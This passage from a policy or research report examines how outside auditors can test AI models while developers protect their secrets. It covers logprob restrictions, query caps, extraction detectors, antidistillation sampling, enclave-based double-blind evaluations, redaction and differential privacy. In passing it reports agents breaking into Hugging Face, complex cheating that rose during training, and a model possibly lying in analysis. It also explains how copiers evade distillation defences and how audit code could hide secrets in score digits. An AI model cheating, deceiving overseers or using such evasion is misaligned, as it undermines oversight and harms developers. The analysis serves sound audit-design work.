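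OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the restriction for GPT-6 Astra in its 3 September entry. The November entry for the GPT-6.2 models doesn't mention logprobs.

Developers found the equivalent exceptions unreliable in earlier models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, they turned reasoning off and asked several models for logprobs. GPT-5.1 returned them for up to five tokens at each step. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but gave server errors when asked for two or more alternatives. A later request for 20 alternatives succeeded on GPT-5.4 and failed on its smaller version. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* received an empty list of logprobs whenever the model had to answer in a fixed format. This would affect an auditor who wanted both a yes-or-no answer and the model's confidence in it.

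OpenAI still offers logit bias for "supported" models in its Chat Completions interface, and its help page lists the same range as in 2024, from −100 to 100. One developer's tests in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that a chat version of GPT-5 supported logit bias and temperature but not logprobs. This combination allowed the slower attack in 2024. An unofficial copy of documentation from Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, lists both logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. If the copy is accurate, Microsoft has closed both routes on those models.

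On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models, and asked whether this was a fault. An unnamed person replied that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that Google no longer returned logprobs for "3.X models".

In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning logprobs overnight, and that the API now refused requests it had previously accepted. One developer added that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them, which conflicts with J_Kvt's report.

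| Model | Logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's documentation |
| Gemini 3 and later | No | Reply on Google's forum |
| Gemini 2.5 | Unclear | Conflicting forum posts |

### Why the companies withhold logprobs

The 2024 changes were a response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues. OpenAI's guide and changelog give no reason for the later restrictions, and neither does the reply on Google's forum.

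Developers have guessed at why OpenAI withholds logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one pointed out that OpenAI had never returned them for reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, and guessed that it had given up on the feature because it was already running a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens. Such guesses can be wrong. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a developer attributed the March 2024 change to a paper on extracting ChatGPT's training data, but another replied that the paper had come out more than three months earlier.

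OpenAI may also withhold logprobs to protect its models' hidden reasoning. Nazir and colleagues reconstructed hidden prompts from logprobs, and a similar method might recover parts of the reasoning trace that OpenAI doesn't show customers. This is also a guess, and it wouldn't explain why a model that always reasons couldn't return logprobs to a trusted evaluator who was allowed to read the trace.

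### Probabilities for evaluators by arrangement

The published rules describe what ordinary customers can get, so OpenAI or Google may or may not give logprobs to particular evaluators under contract. OpenAI does vary other kinds of access by customer. According to OpenAI, separately approved security organisations have been able to use models trained for tasks such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, since August 2026. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quoted the error message "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model". The interface classes this as a permission error, which suggests that OpenAI may be able to allow logprobs for some accounts and not others.

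The best-documented arrangement is the one behind the 2024 attack. Carlini and colleagues chose five OpenAI models because those were the only production models they had advance permission to attack. OpenAI gave them no special interface, since any customer could see the same logprobs at the time.

A developer could offer evaluators something between the 2024 interface and none at all, returning logprobs for the top 20 tokens but refusing logit bias, temperature and lists of banned tokens. In the small model that Nie and colleagues measured, the top 20 tokens held 82 per cent of the probability on average. Evaluators could use these logprobs for many tests of confidence or honesty, but would have no easy way to recover the output matrix. Membership tests on chosen texts would still work, one token at a time, so the developer would need another way to limit them.

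## Query budgets, rate limits and monitoring

Another way to limit an auditor is to cap the number of queries or the amount of text returned. A cap on text can guarantee that no auditor obtains a full copy of the weights. It protects a model's abilities much less, because a student model can learn them from far less text.

### What counting bits can prove

Suppose an auditor receives ten yes-or-no answers. Only 1,024 different sets of answers are possible, so the auditor can tell apart at most 1,024 models, however clever the questions are. The same reasoning applies to longer answers. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the auditor receives $n$ of them, then

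$$\text{information about the weights} \;\le\; n\log_2 V \ \text{bits}$$

The auditor's questions add nothing to this total, because they can depend only on earlier answers, which the formula already counts.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each output token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens carry at most 16.6 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If nobody can compress those weights, the auditor could learn at most 0.2 per cent of them, and copying them all exactly would take at least 480 billion tokens.

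Full logits weaken this guarantee. The last layer computes all 100,000 scores from the hidden vector, so the scores carry about as much information as that vector. With a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 16 bits per number, that is 131,072 bits per position, nearly 8,000 times as much as one token. About 61 million positions, or 61,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, could carry as much information as the weights.

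| What the auditor receives at each position | Most it can carry | Most from a million answers | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 16.6 bits | 2 gigabytes | 0.2% |
| Top 20 tokens with 16-bit logprobs | 652 bits | 82 gigabytes | 8% |
| Full logits | 131,072 bits | 16,400 gigabytes | 16 times as much |

These are upper limits, because an auditor with full logits would still need a method for recovering the inner layers from them, and nobody has published one for a language model.

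A developer who relies on this calculation has to count everything the auditor receives, including response times and error messages. The developer also has to add up the transcripts of everyone who might share them, since 500 auditors with 2 gigabytes each could together hold as many bits as the weights. The calculation is less reassuring for a model made by fine-tuning a public one, because only the changes are secret. A small LoRA update to a model with 7 billion weights might contain 8 million numbers, which take up 16 megabytes at 16 bits each. A 2-gigabyte transcript is more than 100 times that size.

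### Secrets that fit inside the cap

Most of the other secrets in a model are much smaller than 2 gigabytes. Griot and colleagues trained their students on about 500 million tokens of answers from one teacher, which fit into about 1 gigabyte. The 2,000 solutions in the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, at 500 tokens each, would take up 2 megabytes. Students can learn from so little text because they are already trained. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes, and the hidden dimension is a single number.

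A cap that protects the weights of a large model still lets an auditor copy its abilities and extract much of its memorised text. To protect those as well, the developer would have to set the cap far lower, and would soon be allowing fewer answers than an audit needs.

### How many queries an audit needs

To estimate how often a model fails, an auditor draws test questions at random and counts the failures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of questions that is enough whatever the true failure rate. To be within $\varepsilon$ of that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs

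$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 questions, and to within five points about 740. A common approximation, which assumes the error follows a bell curve, gives about 9,600 and 385. An auditor who already knows that the rate is near 2 per cent can estimate it to within one point with about 750 questions.

Rare failures take many more queries to detect. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, an estimate accurate to within one percentage point can't distinguish it from a model that never does.

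| What the auditor wants, with 95% confidence | Queries |
|---|---|
| Failure rate to within five percentage points | 740 |
| Failure rate to within one percentage point | 18,400 |
| At least one example of a 1-in-10,000 failure | 30,000 |
| The rate of a 1-in-10,000 failure, to within a fifth of its value | 960,000 |
| At least one example of a 1-in-a-million failure | 3 million |

The number of queries also grows with the number of separate estimates. An auditor who wants to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points for each of 50 kinds of misuse in each of ten languages needs 370,000 queries, more than twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's campaign.

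An audit may need many answers but not long ones. The 18,400 answers carry up to 38 megabytes at 1,000 tokens each, but only 38 kilobytes at one token each. A cap on total tokens therefore protects the model's secrets better than a cap on queries, and it lets the auditor choose where to use long answers. An auditor can count refusals from very short answers, but needs the full text to judge whether instructions for making a toxin would work.

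A developer could also cap the number of distinct prompts an auditor may send. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) separate a copier's query budget, the total number of calls, from its data budget, the number of distinct prompts. They note that good prompts are hard to produce at scale, while repeating a query is easy. An auditor who asks 198 science questions 100 times each makes 19,800 queries, but a student model trained on the answers would see only 198 problems. The auditor gets a precise failure rate on those questions but little information about others, so a low cap on distinct prompts suits tests of consistency better than searches for unknown failures.

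### Why limits per account don't stop copiers

Rate limits restrict the number of queries per minute or day. At 1,000 queries a day, an auditor would need 18 days for the one-point estimate and more than two and a half years to estimate the rate of the 1-in-10,000 failure. A copier can avoid the limit by opening more accounts. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges each. An honest auditor with one account needs more than that for an estimate to within five points, so a limit strict enough to stop those accounts would also have stopped the auditor.

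### Looking for extraction in traffic

Because single queries from a copier often look ordinary, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test 1,500 queries at a time. Their software turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning, then compares the batch with past traffic that the developer believes to be normal. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

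$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{similarity within the batch} + \text{similarity within normal traffic} - 2\times\text{similarity between them}$$

Each term is an average over pairs of queries. Suppose two queries have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same topic and 0 otherwise, and normal traffic is half cooking and half programming. A batch of only chemistry questions scores 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5. If only a tenth of the batch is chemistry and the rest is normal traffic, the score is 0.015. A tenfold dilution cuts the score a hundredfold, so copiers can hide among other users.

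The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. They tested it on 14 pairings of extraction queries with normal queries.

| Share of extraction queries in the batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector's performance depends heavily on batch size. With 100 queries per batch, it caught fewer than 5 per cent of the batches in which a tenth of the queries were for extraction. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged fewer than 1,500 exchanges each, so a developer would have to pool traffic from several accounts to get a large enough batch.

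The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When extraction queries made up 5 per cent of the traffic recorded as normal, the detector raised false alarms on 63 per cent of normal batches. A copier can also choose questions that resemble normal ones. In one test, this lowered detection from 84 to 70 per cent when extraction queries made up 5 per cent of the batch, but it reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. All these tests used public data sets in place of a real service's traffic.

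### Making answers poor training data

Some defences make a model's answers less useful for training a student, instead of restricting queries. When choosing each token, *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) favours those that would make a small stand-in student worse if it trained on them, while trying to keep the answer correct. According to a talk with the same title, this reduced a student's accuracy from 62 to about 45 per cent while the teacher's stayed at 80 per cent. Most of the teacher's reasoning still looked sensible, but it contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

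A copier can remove some of these fragments. Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from the teacher's answers before training, and this alone raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported figures. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) kept all the answers but gave more weight in training to those that would help the student most. Each answer's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ measures how useful the answer is and a larger $\eta$ favours useful answers more strongly. An answer that repeats one word hundreds of times gets almost no weight. On two mathematics tests, this raised students' accuracy by roughly 50 per cent compared with equal weighting. A copier who could also send new queries might do better still.

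Other changes survive simple cleaning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style and structure of reasoning traces, and student models trained on the traces still did badly after a program called DIPPER had paraphrased them paragraph by paragraph. Someone copying the model with the help of a good language model could rewrite the traces more thoroughly than DIPPER does.

These methods also affect audits, because they can change the model's answers for everyone. Libon and colleagues report that at one setting of antidistillation sampling, student models lost about 40 per cent of their accuracy and the teacher lost about 20 per cent. An auditor who measured the teacher's ability at that setting would underestimate what the model could do without the defence.

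*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing only the random numbers used to pick tokens. The software sorts queries into groups by meaning, counts each account's queries in each group, and derives the random numbers from the group and the count. Any two accounts therefore get the same random numbers for their third question about fractions. Each account on its own gets answers with the usual probabilities, but someone who combines answers from many accounts collects near-duplicates.

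The researchers simulated someone copying a large Qwen model by training student models on its answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems each student solved.

| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
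| HumanEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

Linking the answers removed between a quarter and slightly under half of the students' gains in these four tests. The experiment suited the defence because it used ten rewordings of each question, and rewordings tend to fall into the same group. Diao and colleagues expect less protection against copiers who ask about many subjects, or who work out the groups and send all their similar questions from one account.

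An auditor who uses a single account gets ordinary answers, so this defence doesn't distort the audit or stop the auditor from training a copy. But if 20 testers on a team each ask the same question once from separate accounts, they could all get the same answer and mistake it for strong evidence that the model is consistent. Diao and colleagues recommend that developers offer large evaluations separate access without the linking.

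### What developers' defences achieved in 2026

Anthropic's October 2026 estimate of a 90 to 99 per cent cut rests on early evidence. The estimate counts reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), and can include only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. Copiers can still get ordinary answers. Even a cut of this size might leave a useful amount of data, since 1 to 10 per cent of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be 130,000 to 1.3 million.

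*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article by 许, describes Anthropic's measures against distillation. Classifiers block attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and they wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Accounts that keep trying get tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. In Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on the SWE-bench Verified programming test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning therefore weakened the student but left it with most of the ability.

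In November, OpenAI published results from tests in which six attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning, adapting to the responses they got. 日本時事新聞 reported the average success rates.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

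The model and the defences both changed between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the defences. OpenAI ran the tests itself and did not publish how often the new defences block legitimate requests. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, one attempt in 500 works, which a copier could exploit by trying repeatedly if OpenAI did not also ban between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week.

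Both companies also stopped users from editing a conversation and then asking the model to continue from its old reasoning. Copiers had used such edits to make models print reasoning that the companies deliver only in encrypted form. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the interface to its newest models now returns an error if the user has changed any part of the conversation before a stored piece of reasoning. Developers can instead choose to drop the reasoning and let the model continue without it. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it.

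Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, and auditing is one. An auditor might replay a conversation with one detail changed, such as a sign that the model is being tested, to see whether the model behaves differently. The auditor now has to drop the model's earlier reasoning, and dropping it may itself change the behaviour. A second auditor who continues the first one's test from a saved transcript has the same problem unless the two auditors' accounts are linked.

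### Which limits suit a known auditor

Most of these defences are designed to find anonymous customers who are trying to copy a model. The developer knows who a contracted auditor is, and the auditor usually has only a few accounts, so the developer can enforce a single token budget across those accounts. The auditor could still open ordinary customer accounts, but would learn nothing from them that other customers couldn't.

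Traffic detectors are a poor fit for audits because they flag whatever differs from normal use. One of the four kinds of extraction that Liu and colleagues tested consisted of medical questions, and an auditor checking medical advice would send similar ones. Classifiers that protect reasoning have the same weakness. An auditor testing whether users can extract a model's hidden reasoning has to try it, and may lose the account. The 0.1 per cent error rate that Anthropic reports doesn't apply to such an auditor, whose requests resemble attacks by design.

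Exempting auditors from monitoring would also be risky, since the people who got into Claude Mythos Preview used an evaluation contractor's credentials. A developer could compare an auditor's traffic with the agreed test plan and raise an alarm when they differ. An intruder who used a biology evaluator's account to collect programming solutions would then stand out, as would an auditor who collected them for a rival. But a developer that has the plan can prepare the model for the test, so a third party would have to hold the plan and run the comparison.

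Defences that alter answers are the hardest to reconcile with an audit. If the developer switches them off, the auditor measures the model's real ability but not the product that customers use. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the interface could silently add descriptions of invented tools to a session. An auditor who didn't know this might blame the model for trying to use a tool that doesn't exist. Developers could tell auditors which defences are active and let them test with the defences on and off.

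## Releasing only approved results

Even with a capped and monitored account, an auditor sees the model's answers, which can be used to train a student model or can contain memorised text. The developer can instead run the auditor's test in the same environment as the model and release only what both sides agreed on in advance, such as a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a report the developer has reviewed.

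Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, releases only approved results. A researcher proposes a question, and if the system's owner approves it, the researcher receives only the answer. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study its recommendations this way. They wrote their code using made-up data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before letting it run on the real data. Without seeing the viewing records, the researchers learned that the algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

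### The evaluator's own secrets

Dailymotion could read the researchers' question and code, which people who evaluate AI models often can't allow. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. If test questions end up in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them. Questions about hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.

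An ordinary interface sends every test question to the developer in plain text. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write on behalf of Google that contracts and promises not to log the questions have long kept them confidential. But questions could still end up in a later training run by accident, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

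Published scores can also mislead if a developer can get as many scores as it likes. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published only the best result. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, identifies the company as Meta. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score contained random error, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. On a hidden exam, a developer could also change one answer at a time and see whether the score rose. Evaluators therefore have their own reasons to limit how many results they release.

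### What an enclave protects

An enclave is hardware that runs code on data that neither its operator nor the other party can read. The chip encrypts its memory with a key that it creates at the start of a run and destroys at the end. It also uses secret numbers stored in it during manufacture to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. In a check called attestation, each party compares this signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to and sends its data only if the two match. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and confirm the fingerprint.

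Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a program that takes both balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each then sends their balance to the enclave.

In an audit, the secret inputs are the model's weights and the test questions. The enclave protects both during the run, along with the transcripts, but it doesn't limit what the agreed output reveals. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private queries to language models, explicitly excludes attacks in which a user collects enough answers to deduce the model's weights.

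An enclave protects data only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against the user and the software inside has no security holes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which sells only enclave-based services, so a provider's use of enclaves doesn't guarantee that prompts stay private.

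### How much a verdict reveals

Suppose one of the millionaires could run the program repeatedly and enter any balance. If the other's balance is below $1 billion, the cheat enters $500 million, then $250 million or $750 million depending on the answer, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. Twenty runs can produce $2^{20}$, or about a million, different sequences of answers, which is enough to determine the balance to within $1,000.

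As with the cap on text in the previous section, $k$ yes-or-no answers reveal at most $k$ bits. Suppose an auditor may ask only whether a model's score exceeds some threshold. If they choose each threshold after seeing the last answer, they can find the score to one part in a million with 20 questions. If they must submit all 20 thresholds in advance, they learn only which of 21 bands contains the score, each just under five percentage points wide if evenly spaced. But requiring questions in advance helps only if the auditor can't ask other kinds of question. An auditor who may ask for each binary digit of the score learns just as much from 20 questions fixed in advance as from 20 thresholds chosen one at a time.

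| Released result | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score to the nearest ten per cent | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Score to the nearest whole per cent | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Number correct out of 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Score as an unrounded 64-bit number | up to $2^{64}$ | 64 bits |
| Pass or fail for each of 1,000 questions | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 bits |
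| Written report of 1,000 tokens | $100{,}000^{1000}$ | 16,600 bits |

An auditor would need nearly 17 billion scores, each rounded to a whole per cent, to copy a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Small secrets again get much less protection, because a secret such as a hidden dimension below 65,536 fits into 16 bits.

### Hiding a secret in a score

An auditor who writes the test code can choose what the released bits encode. Suppose a model solves 73.2 per cent of the problems and the code reports 73.28192. The developer sees a plausible score, while the auditor reads the last four digits as the model's hidden dimension. In later runs, the code could put part of a weight in those digits.

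Rounding an audit score to a whole number, such as 73, removes the decimal digits that the audit code could use to leak secrets. The code could still report 74 instead of 73 to signal "yes", but that leaks only one bit and makes the audit less accurate. A fixed output format stops the code from adding extra fields or comments. The developer also needs to control signals outside the result, for instance by making every run take the same amount of time and replacing all error messages with a standard one.

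Audit results can leak information even without dishonest code. If an auditor runs a test of 1,000 questions and then repeats it with one question added, the difference between the two counts of correct answers shows whether the model got that question right. Rounding the scores or adding random noise to them hides most such differences.

Reviewing the code beforehand catches crude tricks, but the evaluator may want to keep its scoring method secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. None of those functions can send data over the network, so if only the evaluator receives the output, the developer's hidden code has no way to send test questions back to the developer.

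The check is weaker against scoring code that the developer can't read, because the code's output is meant to go to the auditor. Using only the arithmetic that scoring requires, the code could add a secret number such as 8192 to the end of a score, turning 73.2 into 73.28192. The developer can limit leaks by giving the code only the model's answers, not the weights, so that it could leak only what the answers contain. Tests that examine the model's internals would still need a strict output format and a developer who reads the code.

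### The enclave pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined tried the method with public stand-ins for their secrets. The model was GPT-2, an old open model, and the test data was five rows from a biology data set. Both sides reviewed and signed the code without seeing each other's data. The result went only to the researcher who started the run. That researcher could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computation.

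The first test with real secrets came in August 2026, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with two evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a safety test called AILuminate. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

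In the published design, only aggregate scores leave the enclave. In its own run, however, AVERI decrypted the model's full responses and its staff graded them, according to Trask, Messing and colleagues. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google did not see either evaluator's prompts or responses, and neither evaluator saw the weights. AVERI later gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT. The partners published their method but no safety score.

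The pilot therefore kept the weights and prompts secret but didn't limit what AVERI could learn from the answers. Google also couldn't read AVERI's traffic, so it couldn't have compared it with an agreed test plan. In a larger audit of this kind, the approved code would have to cap the number and length of the answers.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Google couldn't easily rebuild the software that runs Gemini from open-source parts, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it, and the automatic check didn't cover it either. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to prevent cheating unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test. AVERI accepted the setup knowing that some code remained closed.

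Scaling up to the largest models may create new leaks, because they need many graphics chips, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details about a model.

### Redaction at OpenAI

A developer can also let investigators read the raw material and then control what they publish. This keeps secrets from competitors and the public, though not from the investigators.

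OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the six-day investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but not the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in more detail. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, often many millions of tokens each.

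Most of the removals METR marks concern intellectual property. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures about transcript length and some background on how it trained and used the main model. Raw reasoning might give competitors clues about training methods. Distillation can hardly explain the limit on quotations, since even 100 short pieces are far too few to train a useful student model.

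METR agreed on wording with OpenAI to mark each important removal from its report, and the first page states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. Readers know where something is missing, but they can't judge whether the missing material would have changed their minds.

Limiting the investigation to agreed questions probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to MINT, OpenAI reported on the day METR published that rates of complex cheating had risen during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was outside the investigators' remit. Michael Chen, who advises California's emergency services office on AI science, called for a "third-party deep dive"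 into these findings.

Another critic blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators. No law required OpenAI to grant either. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident didn't trigger California's reporting rules, which cover a narrow set of events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks arising outside an evaluation. In the PySyft projects, too, owners could refuse any question, and Beers and Toner want legislation that would require them to accept important questions.

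METR defends the arrangement as a good precedent and praises OpenAI for sharing so much. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Caution may therefore have shaped the report in ways readers can't see, though METR stands by its conclusions. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

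### Redaction at Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

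Anthropic's argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research may also show others how to do it. But readers have to take METR's central estimate largely on trust. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results, and the published assessment can only partly do that.

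Redaction didn't prevent an unfavourable finding. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic objected to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to METR, so it could let a second evaluator check the estimate under the same confidentiality terms.

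## What differential privacy can and cannot protect in an audit

The redactions in METR's reports depended on people's judgement of what each passage might reveal. Differential privacy replaces this judgement with a calculation. Whoever releases a result adds enough random noise that no single protected record can change the probability of any result by much. This works well for individual records in a large data set, but it does not hide the model trained on them. Noise strong enough to hide the whole model would make the audit's verdict nearly useless.

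### The definition

Two data sets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $A$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D)\in A)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in A)+\delta$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If a procedure returns a certain answer 20 per cent of the time, replacing one patient's record could raise that figure to at most 22.1 per cent or lower it to no less than 18.1 per cent. The factor is 7.4 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and nearly 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

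Calling an algorithm differentially private doesn't guarantee much protection, because the protection depends on both $\varepsilon$ and what counts as one record (Demelius, Kern and Trügler, 2023, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*). The record could be a sentence, a document, everything one person wrote, or the model itself.

### Releasing a statistic

Suppose a developer holds 10,000 private conversations, and an auditor wants to know what share of them contain dangerous medical advice. The record is one conversation. Replacing it changes the share by at most 0.01 percentage points, a quantity called the sensitivity. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, whose average size is

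$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}=\frac{0.01}{0.1}=0.1\ \text{percentage points}$$

If the true share is 3.2 per cent, the auditor might see 3.1 or 3.3. This noise adds little error, because a sample of 10,000 conversations already leaves an uncertainty of nearly 0.2 points. The auditor can process the noisy figure in any way, or combine it with other information, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

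Further statistics about the same conversations weaken the privacy guarantee because their values of $\varepsilon$ add up, a rule called composition. If the auditor wants 100 statistics and the total must stay at 0.1, each gets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and noise of about 10 percentage points, which is too much to measure a share of 3.2 per cent. More careful accounting helps a little, but with Gaussian noise and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the noise still has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

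Splitting the conversations into 100 separate groups keeps the privacy losses from adding up, since each conversation then affects only one statistic. But one conversation can change the statistic for a group of 100 by one percentage point, so each statistic still needs 10 points of noise. An auditor who wants a breakdown by language and topic therefore needs many more records or a much larger $\varepsilon$.

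### Training a model privately

A developer can also treat the trained model as the output and add the noise during training. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one the gradient that would reduce the model's error on it, and moves the weights by the average. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

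$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i\in B}\text{clip}(g_i,C)+\sigma C\chi\right)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $B$ for the batch, $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$, $\sigma$ for the amount of noise and $\chi$ for a list of random numbers, one per weight. Clipping with $C = 1$ shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. This limits how much any one example can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each step uses a little of the privacy budget, and accounting software adds up the total.

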